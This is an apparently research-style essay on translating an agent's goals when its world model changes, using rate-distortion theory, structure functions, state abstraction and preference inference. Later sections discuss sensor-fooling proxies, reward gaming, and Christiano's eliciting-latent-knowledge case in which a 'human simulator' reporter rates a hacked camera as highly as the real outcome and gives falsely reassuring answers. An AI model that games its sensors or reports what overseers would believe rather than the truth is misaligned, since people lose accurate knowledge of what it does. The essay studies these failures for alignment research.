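Let p(s) be the probability of new state s, and let φ(o|s) be a probabilistic bridge, as before. Old state o then comes up with overall probability q(o) = Σ p(s) · φ(o|s), summed over the new states. The rate of the bridge is the mutual information between new and old states:

I(new; old) = Σ p(s) · φ(o|s) · log₂ (φ(o|s) / q(o)).

A map's rate is the average number of bits of information that the old state provides about the new one. If the five cells of the corridor are equally likely, M12, M23, M34 and M45 each have a rate of 1.92 bits. Identifying a cell exactly takes 2.32 bits, so each map discards 0.4 bits.

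The distortion d(s, o) is a number, zero or greater, that measures how badly old state o represents new state s. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit D:

R(D) = min { I(new; old) : average d(s, o) ≤ D }.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* recounts Shannon's proof that R(D) is also the number of bits per state that the best code needs when it encodes long runs of states together. Long runs are needed because half a bit is too little to send anything about one coin toss, but at the same rate a code has 500 bits to describe a thousand tosses.

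Like de Blanc's criterion, rate-distortion theory does not penalize maps that are hard to describe. A bridge that randomly assigns each of a million new states to one of two old ones has a rate of at most one bit, but writing it down takes about a million bits. An agent that wants a simple bridge has to count those bits separately.

### Computing the curve

To find a point on the curve, we fix a number β and minimise

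I(new; old) + β · (average distortion).

A small β favours keeping few bits, and a large β favours low distortion. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently found an algorithm for this in 1972. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as alternating between two updates:

1. Start with any bridge that gives every old state some probability.
2. Compute the overall probability q(o) of each old state under the current bridge.
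3. Set each φ(o|s) to q(o) · 2^(−β·d(s,o)), then divide by the sum over old states so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the bridge stops changing, and record its rate and distortion.

Step 2 finds the best q for the current bridge and step 3 finds the best bridge for the current q, so the total never rises. The algorithm converges to the global minimum. Running it for many values of β traces out the curve.

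As an example, take four equally likely new states, each consisting of a position bit (left or right) and an infection bit (healthy or infected). The old model has only the states "left" and "right", and the distortion is 1 if the bridge gives the wrong position and 0 otherwise. With β = 2, a wrong position gets a factor of 2⁻² = 1/4 in step 3. Starting from a bridge that gives "left" an overall probability of 0.8, the algorithm proceeds like this:

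| Round | q("left") | Probability of "left" when the position is left | Probability of "left" when the position is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The final bridge gives the wrong position 20% of the time and has a rate of 0.28 bits. In general, R(D) = 1 − H(D) for D up to 1/2, where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). The infection bit doesn't affect any of these numbers, because the distortion doesn't depend on it.

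### Position or infection

Suppose the agent can keep exactly one of the two bits. One bridge keeps the position and the other keeps the infection status. A healthy state has utility 1 and an infected state has utility 0. We can measure distortion as the error in predicting position or as the error in estimating utility.

| Bridge | Rate | Average error in position | Average error in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
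| Keeps position | 1 bit | 0 | 1/2 |
| Keeps infection | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 |

Each bridge is perfect under one distortion function and no better than guessing under the other. The bridges have equal rates, and both distortion functions give the same rate-distortion curve, 1 − H(D). Someone therefore has to decide whether health matters more than position, which is the kind of judgement that counting bits was meant to replace.

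Using a neutral distortion, the number of bits still missing once the old state is known, does not remove the need for the decision. For a deterministic bridge, the bits kept and the bits missing add up to the entropy of the new state. Both bridges keep one bit and lose one, so they tie. The four order-preserving maps of the corridor tie for the same reason.

Using the lost utility as the distortion requires a utility for every new state, but the agent was looking for a bridge because it had no such utilities. If the old model had no concept of infection, the agent can't use the old utility function to work out how much losing the infection bit would matter.

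Predictive accuracy is easier to measure, but it is a poor substitute. Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a learned state can be enough to predict every future observation while leaving out distinctions that determine the best action. In the example, if the agent's sensors detect only position and infection doesn't affect movement, the position bit predicts all future readings as well as the full state does. An agent that chose its bridge by predictive accuracy would therefore discard the infection bit.

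### Natural stopping points

Perhaps the detailed model itself can show where to stop. Rate-distortion theory deals in averages over random states, but Kolmogorov proposed a version for a single string x in 1974. The summaries are finite sets A that contain x, like the models in the definition of sophistication, and the structure function gives the size of the smallest such set that a program of at most α bits can list:

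h_x(α) = min { log₂|A| : x is in A and K(A) ≤ α }.

No two-part description of x can be much shorter than K(x), so h_x(α) never falls below K(x) − α by more than a constant. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call this lower limit the sufficiency line in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. The minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest set at which the curve reaches this line, is a natural place to stop.

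For example, let x be Grünwald's sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four 0s for every 1. The set of all strings of that length is easy to describe, but picking x out of it takes 10,000 bits. Adding the number of ones to the set's description takes about 13 more bits and reduces the bits needed to pick out x to about 7,200. After that, each bit added to the description shortens the second part by only one bit, because it just records where particular ones are. Those positions are noise, so the summary should include the number of ones, which is a real regularity, and stop there.

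Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, at every level α, the smallest set also fits x as well as any set that simple can, up to logarithmic terms. A good fit means that x has no simple property that makes it unusual among the members of the set. They also prove that the curve can take essentially any shape that its definition allows, so for some strings it stays well above the line until the summary is nearly K(x) bits long. If a world model were such a string, no short summary would capture all its regularities.

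We can also choose a distortion function and ask for the shortest approximation to one particular string:

r_x(δ) = min { C(y) : d(x, y) ≤ δ },

where C(y) is the plain complexity of the approximation y. In *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that these curves can have sudden drops that Shannon's averaged curve does not. For some long strings, the share of wrong digits in the best approximation falls from a third to a sixth when the description reaches about 0.08 bits per digit. An agent using that distortion should clearly spend enough bits to get past the drop.

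They also tested the idea on an image of a cross with random noise, using an ordinary compressor to estimate complexity. An approximation of about 250 bits differed from the clean cross in only three pixels. Longer approximations resembled the clean cross less because they included more of the noise, and reproducing the noisy image exactly took about 3,100 bits. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, by de Rooij and Vitányi, reports good denoising on several kinds of data, although the search for the best approximation is slow.

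These stopping points separate regular details from irregular ones, whether or not the details are important. Vereshchagin and Vitányi suggest that a picture of rain could be sent over a limited channel by saying only that it shows rain and letting the receiver place the drops at random. Suppose instead that the data record who is infected in a town of a million people, and that 10,000 are infected at random. Stating how many are infected takes about 20 bits, and listing them takes about 80,800 more. The structure function treats the list as noise, so an agent that stopped at the natural point would know how many people needed treatment but not which ones.

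### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed another way to decide which bits matter. Instead of choosing a distortion function, we choose a variable Y that the old state should help to predict, and minimise

I(new; old) − β · I(old; Y).

This is the information bottleneck, which amounts to rate-distortion with D(p(y|s)‖p(y|o)) as the distortion. The distortion is zero when the old state predicts Y as well as the new state does. The algorithm is like Blahut and Arimoto's, with a third step that recomputes the predictions p(y|o) in each round. Abel notes that the algorithm finds only a local optimum, and that a closely related problem is NP-hard.

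The judgement now lies in choosing Y. The bottleneck keeps position if Y is where a person will be tomorrow, and infection if Y is whether the person will need a doctor. Even in the corridor, where nothing is hidden on purpose, a small change in Y reverses the ranking of the bridges. This happens when all five cells are equally likely and Y changes from the current sensor reading to the reading after one random step whose direction the agent knows.

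| Variable to predict | Bits lost by M12 or M45 | Bits lost by M23 or M34 |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 0.4 | 0 |
| Next reading | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both readings | 0.4 | 0.2 |

M12 merges the left end with its neighbour, so it loses the current reading. The merge does not affect predictions of the next reading, because a step left from either cell ends at the wall and a step right from either ends in the interior. M23 merges two interior cells that have the same current reading, but only one of them is a single step from the left wall, so it keeps the current reading and loses information about the next one. All four maps have the same rate, so which pair is better depends on whether the agent cares about the current reading or the next one.

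The bottleneck objective also doesn't depend on how the old states are labeled. If we swap old cells 1 and 4 throughout a bridge, both terms of the objective stay the same, because mutual information depends only on which new states are grouped together. An agent using the swapped bridge would walk to the left end of the corridor when its goal was the right end. The method can therefore suggest which new states to merge, but something else has to match the merged states with the old ones.

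### State abstraction in reinforcement learning

This problem has a practical form in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agent learns faster if it can treat many detailed states as one, provided it can still act well. Abel uses the bottleneck with an expert's choice of action as the variable to predict. The DIBS algorithm looks for a deterministic map that minimises the entropy of the abstract state plus β times the average divergence between the expert's action probabilities and those of an agent that sees only abstract states. Abel tested it with β from 0 to 20 in Four Rooms, a grid divided into four connected rooms, and tested a related method on the Atari game Breakout.

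Abel also derives a guarantee that an agent whose average divergence from the expert is at most k loses at most √(2k) times the maximum possible value. The proof doesn't account for how errors accumulate. Suppose the expert earns one point per step by staying put, while an imitator has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a place with no points and no way back. If each future step counts 0.1% less than the one before, the expert's value is 1,000 and the imitator's is about 90. The divergence is only about 0.01, so the guarantee would limit the loss to about 142 points, but the actual loss is about 910. Small divergences in each decision can therefore add up to a large loss, and a correct bound needs another factor that grows with the agent's horizon.

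Other experiments by Abel show that learning depends heavily on which states are merged. In one version of Four Rooms, every cell had a colour that was irrelevant to the task, and abstractions that merged states with similar values sped up learning. In a 15 × 15 version without colours, similar abstractions reduced about 200 states to about 150 on average and had almost no effect on learning. An abstraction designed by hand, with one state per room, ruined learning.

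Even an abstraction that permits nearly optimal behaviour can prevent an agent from learning it. Abel describes a chain of three states with a large reward at the far end, and an abstraction that merges the first two. R-Max, a standard learning algorithm, tries moving left, moving right and staying, in rotation. It steps back and forth between the merged states without reaching the third, so it treats the third as unreachable and collects only a tiny reward forever.

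*Deciding What to Model* (2022) uses rate-distortion theory to choose which simplified model an agent should learn. It also has a version in which the simplified models have fewer states than the real environment.

More recent work adjusts the amount of detail during learning. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, compresses states and actions together, using a distortion that compares the rewards and the next states of two state–action pairs. Rosas proves that the error in the agent's estimate of value is at most

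(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures what the simplification itself distorts. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error, since more practice at that level would gain little.

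Rosas tested this on three small tasks: Four Rooms, a taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger, and a room whose door needs a key. The table gives the effective number of state–action pairs each method kept, as a share of all pairs. The adaptive method's figure is from when it first reached an optimal policy. The exact method merges only pairs that are equivalent for planning.

| Task | All pairs | Exact method | Adaptive method | Share of states kept | Share of actions kept |
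|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 86.4% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33.3% | 15.9% | 66.5% | 23.9% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20.1% | 13.3% | 37.3% | 35.7% |

The adaptive method can discard more because it only has to preserve a good policy, while the exact method preserves the value of every state. The last two columns show that the reduction comes mostly from states in Four Rooms and mostly from actions in Taxi.

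*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, which usually reread their whole history before each action. The method searches for a short program that updates a summary after every step, and this summary replaces the history. The summaries cut the model's average input by up to 71% in the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld and up to 57% in the science tasks of ScienceWorld. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, but this difference could easily be chance (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3).

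Chittepu and colleagues require only that success does not fall by more than a set amount. Requiring the success rate to stay close in both directions would be stricter, and requiring the agent to behave almost as before would be stricter still. They prove that each relaxation never makes the shortest acceptable summary longer. Any reduction in length comes from requiring less of the summary, which can omit anything the measure of success leaves out without affecting the score.

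In all these experiments, the reward or the expert's policy is already defined on the detailed states. In Four Rooms, the reward is in a known cell, and the expert that DIBS imitates knows what to do in every state it visits. An agent in an ontological crisis has a goal defined only in the coarse model, so it must translate the goal into its new model before it can use these methods to compress that model.

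### When a correct map drops something dangerous

Even a perfect bridge to human concepts might discard a fact that people would badly want to know. Paul Christiano, who works on aligning AI with human intentions, considers an AI that answers questions by mapping its own detailed model of the world to a human's simpler one. If only the AI's model includes bacteria, the map drops them. When bacteria give Alice a cough, the cough then looks random in the human's model, although the AI's model includes its exact cause.

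His more alarming example is a plan that involves building tiny machines that could easily overpower people but have no counterpart in the human model. After the translation, people still seem to be in control. Someone who asked the AI whether humans were safe and free to make up their own minds could get a falsely reassuring answer, even though the map had worked as intended.

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it is probably tolerable. People do not need to understand every part of a plan at once. If they stay safe, keep their options open and can think well, they can learn about the tiny machines later and decide what to do. The machines could interfere with that process only by affecting something people have concepts for. For example, they might slightly bias events in people's brains so that people eventually chose to make more paperclips. Each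 event would look random in the human model, but an AI that knew about the bias could report that the events as a whole favoured paperclips, without explaining the machines.

One objection is that the AI might not know what the machines will do decades from now. Christiano replies that an AI able to cause or prevent such harm must be doing some abstract reasoning about long-term effects, and people could ask for its conclusions. If computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either understand in general terms what they will bring about or simulate them, and either way it has knowledge it could translate. He tentatively concludes that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand. His argument assumes that the AI honestly reports what it knows. He treats the danger that training will favour a wrong map with a shorter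 description as a separate and more serious problem.

In terms of distortion, his argument is about how far ahead the coarse model predicts. If distortion is the error in predicting a person's position one minute from now, the infection bit is useless, but if it is the error over the next month, the bit matters because infected people may stay in bed. Any dropped fact that eventually affects something in the coarse model adds to the distortion over a long enough period.

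The argument does not cover goals that concern a dropped fact for its own sake. An agent that wants nobody to be infected, including people who never develop symptoms, needs the infection bit even if it never affects anything else in the coarse model. Long-term consequences give no reason to keep the bit, so the agent's designers would have to put it into the distortion function.

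## Shortest map or shortest translated utility function

A bridge translates everything in the old model, including the parts the agent doesn't care about. An agent that only wants to stand in a particular cell could skip the bridge and look for a short utility function on the new states. It would then count the bits needed to describe that utility function instead of the bits needed to describe the bridge, and the two counts can lead to different translations.

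### Three lengths to minimise

The two-part criterion minimises

L(f) + L(new model | old model, f)

and then sets U′(s) = U(f(s)), where U is the old utility function and U′ the translated one. The agent could instead minimise the length of the translated utility function itself,

L(U′),

or its length when the old utility function comes free of charge,

L(U′ | U).

The two-part criterion needs only the constraint that f maps states to states, because the residual penalises maps that fit badly. The other two formulas have no term for fit, so a constant utility function minimises both. In the corridor, a simple code for a goal gives the number of cells, out of five, that have utility 1 and then identifies them. Encoding a goal of reaching one particular cell takes log₂ 6 + log₂ 5 ≈ 4.9 bits, and encoding a goal of reaching either of two cells takes about 5.9. A constant takes 2.6 bits, because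 the code needs only the count. An agent with a constant utility function has no reason to do anything, which is the problem the agent was trying to solve.

One possible constraint is that U′ must come from a bridge on an approved list. Another is that U′ must agree with U in familiar situations. The essay *technical model refinement formalism* uses a constraint of the second kind, with a map q from the familiar part of the new model to the old model. A new reward function R* is a "refactoring" of the old reward R if R*(s) = R(q(s)) on that part, and it is a natural refactoring if it is also simple. If there is not exactly one natural refactoring, the change of model "splinters" the reward.

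Suppose the end cells and their neighbours are familiar, and the goal is old cell 2. Every refactoring then gives utility 1 to new cell 2 and 0 to new cells 1, 4 and 5, but the middle cell can have either value. Minimising L(U′) gives the middle cell 0 only because naming one cell takes a slightly shorter description than naming two.

Minimising L(U′ | U) can also give a result that depends on how the cells are numbered. If both models number their cells from the left, a very short program copies the old table, and "stand in cell 4" stays unchanged even though the corridor now ends at cell 5. Numbering from the right would give the correct answer. De Blanc's requirement that relabelling the states should change nothing rules this out, but the agent has to impose that requirement separately.

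Both formulas also measure the length of an expression, and the same preference can be written in many ways. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding any constant doesn't change the preference it represents (Abel and Ho 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*). Utilities of 17.3 at the right end and 4.9 elsewhere express the same preference as 1 and 0, but take more digits to write. A fair comparison therefore uses the shortest utility function for each preference. Abel and Ho mention the description length of preferences as a question for further research.

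Rewards that add up over time have even more equivalent forms. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour alone cannot distinguish a reward r from

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) · p(s′|s, a) − h(s),

where h is any function of the state, β is the discount factor and the sum is over next states s′. In the old corridor, one choice of h converts a reward for being at the right end into a penalty for every step left. But p contains the old model's rules of movement, so the two rewards may stop being equivalent when the rules change. If the corridor turned out to be a ring, an agent with the converted reward would walk round it forever, while an agent with the original reward would step back and forth at the old right end. The agent should therefore translate its goal first and shorten it afterwards.

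### The goal decides which cell is which

The next table shows which new cells have utility 1 under each of the four order-preserving maps.

| Goal | M12 | M23 | M34 | M45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old cell 2 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Old cell 3 | 4 | 4 | 3, 4 | 3 |
| Old cell 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4, 5 |

If the agent breaks the tie between M23 and M34 by the length of the translated utility function, its choice of map depends on what it wants. M34 gives the shorter function by one bit for old cell 2, and M23 does for old cell 3.

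Two robots with the same old model, new model and evidence can disagree about how the models correspond just because they want different things. Suppose one robot wants to be in old cell 2 and the other wants to be in old cell 3. The first adopts M34 and concludes that the middle cell is part of old cell 3, while the second adopts M23 and concludes that it is part of old cell 2.

The same rule can make an agent careless. If the floor of old cell 2 is unsafe and the agent wants to be anywhere else, M34 again gives the shorter function, because naming one bad cell takes fewer bits than naming two. The agent would then treat the middle cell as safe without evidence that it is.

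Adding the utility function's length to the two-part total doesn't help. With old cell 2 as the goal, M34 comes first, M12 and M45 follow 0.15 bits behind, and M23 comes last, 1 bit behind M34. A map that gets one of the ends wrong now beats M23, which tied for the best fit.

If we add up the lengths for all four goals, the result no longer depends on the goal. Each map gives two counterparts to one old cell and one counterpart to each of the others, so the sum is the same for all four maps. But then the utility functions don't help us choose between the maps.

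Fitting a model to a goal is often sensible. Abel and Ho give the example of a driver who leaves bike paths out of a mental map of the town. Cars cannot use the paths, so omitting them does not change which route is best. The choice between M23 and M34, however, changes which cells are worth standing in.

When several translations remain, the agent can look for an action that suits all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever does best under the least favourable reward that fits the evidence. If old cell 2 is the goal and only M23 and M34 remain, the agent should go to new cell 2, which has utility 1 under both. If M12 also remains, no cell has utility 1 under all three maps. The essay *reward splintering for ai design* treats simplicity as one of several guides for extending a value to new cases,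 along with consistency, conservatism and analogy with other values. It recommends a conservative mix if more than one extension remains.

### A short goal about the sensor

"Stand where the sensor reads 'right end'" gives every cell of the old corridor the same utility as "stand in old cell 4". It is also shorter, since naming one of three readings takes about 1.6 bits and naming one of five cells takes about 2.3. In a corridor of a million cells, naming a cell takes about 20 bits, but there are still only three readings. (A language with a short phrase for "the last cell" would narrow the gap.)

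Requiring agreement in familiar cases does not exclude the sensor goal, because it agrees in all of them. The difference appears when the new model includes a way to fool the sensor, such as a card that makes it read "right end" in any cell. The new model then has ten states, five with the card up and five with it down. The sensor goal gives utility 1 to all five states with the card up, and to cell 5 with the card down. An agent at the left end can satisfy it by lifting the card, whereas walking to cell 5 takes four steps. (A bridge can go wrong in a similar way, if it maps each new state to whatever an observer would conclude from the readings.)

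In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) tries to avoid this by stating the goal in terms of the model the agent learns. In one example, the environment has three on–off variables. The agent can observe two of them, and its goal is to match the third. It can overwrite its own readings but has no reason to, because it needs accurate ones to estimate the hidden variable. One of the variables takes an unexpected value 1% of the time, so old readings go out of date.

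The designers cannot specify the hidden variable in advance, because the agent has not yet learned its model. Instead, they describe it as "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent searches its learned model for a match. Hibbard acknowledges that such a description may match nothing, or several things. If a later model had two hidden variables, naming either would take one bit, so description length would not show which one the designers meant.

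A substitute goal, or proxy, is rarely safe to pursue. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy ungameable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. When the agent can choose any randomised policy, this requires one of the two rewards to be constant, unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only imperfect proxy that is always safe in this sense is a constant one, which is also the shortest to describe but gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

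### Finding carbon in a new physics

The diamond-making machine's goal mentions only carbon atoms and the bonds between them, so to translate it the machine only has to find those two things in nuclear physics. A bridge between the two world models must also translate iron, water and the inside of the sun.

If the translation is a list, specifying one concept takes far fewer bits than specifying the whole list. For example, there are about 250 stable kinds of nucleus, belonging to 80 elements. Listing the element for each kind takes 250 × log₂ 80 ≈ 1,580 bits. Two of the 250 are carbon, and specifying them takes about 23 bits, 8 for how many there are and 15 for which ones.

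The general rule that matches atom types to proton numbers removes most of this advantage, because it is about as long as the same rule for carbon alone.

Translating everything also helps expose wrong maps. If the machine only has to find carbon, the rule "type 6 means six neutrons" is as short as "type 6 means six protons" and fits nearly all the carbon it has ever seen, because about 99% of carbon atoms have six of each. The neutron rule excludes carbon-13 and counts the most common form of boron as carbon, but the machine may have little evidence against it. If the machine has to translate all the elements, the rule becomes "type k means k neutrons", and the residual would have to correct most of the periodic table. For example, ordinary hydrogen has one proton and no neutrons, and ordinary iron has 26 protons and 30 neutrons.

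The disadvantage of a whole map is that its length depends mostly on things the goal doesn't mention. Suppose an exception that gets carbon right takes 30 bits to state and shortens the residual by 20 bits. The map with the shortest total description omits the exception, so the machine makes the wrong material. Designers could give extra weight to the parts of the residual that concern carbon, but then the map would depend on the goal again.

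A whole map must also assign old states to things with no good counterpart. In the sun's core, nuclei have lost their electrons, so nothing there is an atom in the old sense. A machine looking only for diamonds can give all such states utility 0.

### Simplicity and human preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a similar problem, in which an observer tries to work out what a person wants. The observer knows what the person would do in every state and tries to split this behaviour into a reward function R, which represents the person's wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) equals that behaviour.

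Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward. If the person always steps right in the four-cell corridor, all of these pairs fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Seeks the most reward over time | 1 at the right end, 0 elsewhere |
| Always steps right, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for stepping right, 0 for stepping left |
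| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for stepping right, 0 for stepping left |
| Seeks the least reward over time | −1 at the right end, 0 elsewhere |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate pairs and prove that such pairs are always among the shortest that fit the behaviour. A short program can recover the behaviour from any pair by applying the planner to the reward, so the behaviour is hardly more complex than the simplest pair. Another short program can build each degenerate pair from the behaviour. The proof assumes a language in which both programs are short, since a language could be rigged to encode the true pair as a single digit.

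The last pair in the table is the first pair with both signs reversed. Reversing them takes only a few bits, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite. Penalising running time does not help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because the reward is trivial in one degenerate pair and the planner is trivial in the others.

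Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would endorse is much longer than the shortest. They argue that it has to contain many details about bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is less secure, because the degenerate pairs all contain the behaviour, and the shortest description of the behaviour might use the person's real planner and wants. The real pair would then be about as short as the degenerate pairs and its own negative, so length still would not single it out.

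*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes that human values are irreducibly complex. We can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen the stranger near one, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value. This suggests that once we know a person's existing values, extending them to new cases may take few bits. But the inference assumes that the stranger's values fit together rationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that observation cannot supply this kind of assumption.

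More observation does not help either. The follow-up essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two hypotheses always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability. This is harmless for two versions of a physical theory, because either version predicts equally well. It matters for preferences because someone may act on them, and the first and last pairs in the table call for opposite actions.

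Later work adds assumptions or uses a different kind of data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes a person uses the same planner in many tasks. The person could still be minimising the negated reward in all of them, so the paper also assumes the planner is close to optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning. It finds that if we know only that their average regret tends to zero, we can in general recover only the preferred action in each state. Stronger assumptions about how the person errs give guarantees about the whole reward function.

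*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for data in which people choose between pairs of options. It adds a default, a tendency to choose one option regardless of its merits. If people choose A over B 80% of the time, the log-odds of choosing A are about 1.39. With full attention and a default of 2.39 in favour of A, a reward that puts B one unit above A fits these choices exactly, because 2.39 − 1 = 1.39.

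*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead collects examples of behaviour whose rewards are already known and trains a model to predict the reward from the behaviour. This method approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow, and it came close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. But the behaviour must come from the same distribution in training and in use. An agent that has just discovered nuclear physics has no examples with known rewards from the unfamiliar part of its new model.

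### How far the result applies to bridges

An agent that changes its world model already has its old utility function, so it knows more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. Because that function fixes the reward, the agent cannot reverse the signs of the planner and the reward together. One familiar pair of states with different utilities is enough to rule out the negated goal.

The degenerate pairs do have a counterpart, the map f₀ that sends every new state to old cell 2 and so makes any translated utility function constant. If the residual can be any program, it can be the shortest one that computes the new model from the old one without using f₀, so the total is K(new | old) plus a constant. Any other bridge and its residual also give a program that computes the new model from the old one, so their total can be lower than K(new | old) by at most a constant. The total for f₀ is therefore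 within a constant of the best bridge's total in every universal language, however large the models are.

The same map did badly in the corridor because the code there lets the receiver use the old model only through the bridge. A designer who wants short descriptions to favour useful bridges has to add this restriction, because a general-purpose language does not include it.

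## When a wrong bridge has the shorter description

An agent that uses the constant map f₀ has no preferences, so its designers would soon notice the mistake. A more dangerous wrong bridge gives the right answer in every case that people can check. It sends each state of the new model to whatever a person would believe after seeing the observations. Christiano has argued that this bridge may take fewer bits to describe than the correct one.

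### Two maps that agree until someone hacks the camera

In Christiano's formal version, a human and an AI receive the same observations, such as videos, but have different world models. The human's model is (S, P, Ω, O), where S is the set of possible histories of the world, P gives each history a probability, Ω is the set of possible observations, and O specifies what the human would observe in each history. The AI's model is (S′, P′, Ω, O′), which shares only Ω with the human's.

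The intended map c takes each history in S′ to the history in S that describes the same events. To answer a question, the AI works out which of its own histories fit the observations, translates them with c, and reads off the answer in human terms. The indirect map c* ignores everything about a history except the observation it would produce. It returns the probabilities that a human would assign after seeing that observation:

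c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

Suppose a video shows a cat in a room. In the AI's history REAL′ the cat is there, and in FAKE′ the room is empty but a hacker has fed the camera a recording of a cat. Before watching, the human thinks there is a 50% chance that the cat is there, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that, if the room is empty, the camera has been hacked to show a cat. After watching, the human thinks the cat is there with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 99.9%.

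| AI's history | Video | Intended map c | Indirect map c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL′ | Cat | Cat in the room | 99.9% cat, 0.1% hacked camera |
| FAKE′ | Cat | Empty room, hacked camera | 99.9% cat, 0.1% hacked camera |

An agent that chose plans using c* would rate hacking the camera as highly as bringing in a cat, just as it would if given a short goal about the sensor. Labelled examples do not correct this if people can label only the cases they understand, because the two maps agree on those cases.

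### What each map costs

Christiano compares two hypotheses that a learning process might settle on. Both contain the AI's model W′, the meaning of human language and a model of how people behave. The main difference is that the good hypothesis has to specify c, while the bad one has to specify W, the human's world model.

W takes fewer bits to specify because both models describe the same world. If the learning process is restricted to human models that agree with W′ in ordinary cases, W has to be distinguished from fewer alternatives. Suppose W takes 1,000 bits in some code, and the models that agree with W′ have a combined probability of 2^(−700) under that code. Choosing only among those models shortens the description of W to 300 bits. The good hypothesis is then shorter only if c takes fewer than 300 bits.

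He suspects that it usually takes more. Using c to translate the AI's histories and their probabilities yields something close to the human's world model, so choosing c is an indirect way of choosing W. People plausibly arrive at their world models by looking for simple models that predict well. A code that favours such models therefore suits W almost perfectly, but there is no particular reason why a code for maps should suit W equally well.

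With shortest programs, we can state the difference more exactly. One way to describe c and W together is to give c first and then whatever it leaves out of W. Another is to give W first and then c. The totals are equal up to logarithmic terms, so

K(c|W′) − K(W|W′) ≈ K(c|W, W′) − K(W|c, W′).

The correct map therefore has the longer description when picking it out, given both models, takes more bits than listing where the human's model departs from a perfect translation of the AI's. In the corridor that grew from a million cells to a million and one, picking out a particular map takes about 20 bits and listing the departures takes almost none. Awkwardly, the wrong map does better the more closely people's beliefs match a translation of the AI's.

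Christiano calls his argument shaky. He has no exact definition of "agree in ordinary cases", doubts that a learning process can impose such a strong condition, and has not worked through a concrete example of W, W′ and c. As a possible solution, he suggests that an AI that needs W anyway to predict people could specify c first and use it to shorten the description of W. In the ideal code, including c then adds only K(c|W, W′) bits to the total, so this works best when the two models nearly determine which map is right.

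### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to label.

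In the test case, the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. A direct translator is a reporter that computes the human's variables from the predictor's. A human simulator is a reporter that takes only the actions and the video and reasons as the human would. Both answer every training question correctly, so the labels can't be used to tell them apart.

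A complexity penalty seems at first to favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain the human's entire model and a way of reasoning with it, whereas the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Designers could also train a separate reporter for each question, so that a translator would need only a few concepts while a simulator would still need the whole human model.

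Only the translator's length depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The translator is short if the predictor models rigid bodies, but it grows longer if the predictor models molecules, then atoms, then fields. If the simulator takes 10,000 bits and the translator takes 2,000 plus 1,000 for each such layer, the simulator is shorter from the ninth layer on. Christiano and colleagues concede that physics has a limited number of layers, but point out that existing neural networks may already be complicated enough to make the translator long.

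A strict limit on length can therefore rule out the true translator. If designers allow the reporter 10,000 bits and the translator needs 12,000, no amount of training data will produce it. If the predictor already computes something close to the human concept, a short function can read it off, but designers then have to find such a predictor. An enormous lookup table, for example, would have no useful intermediate results to read.

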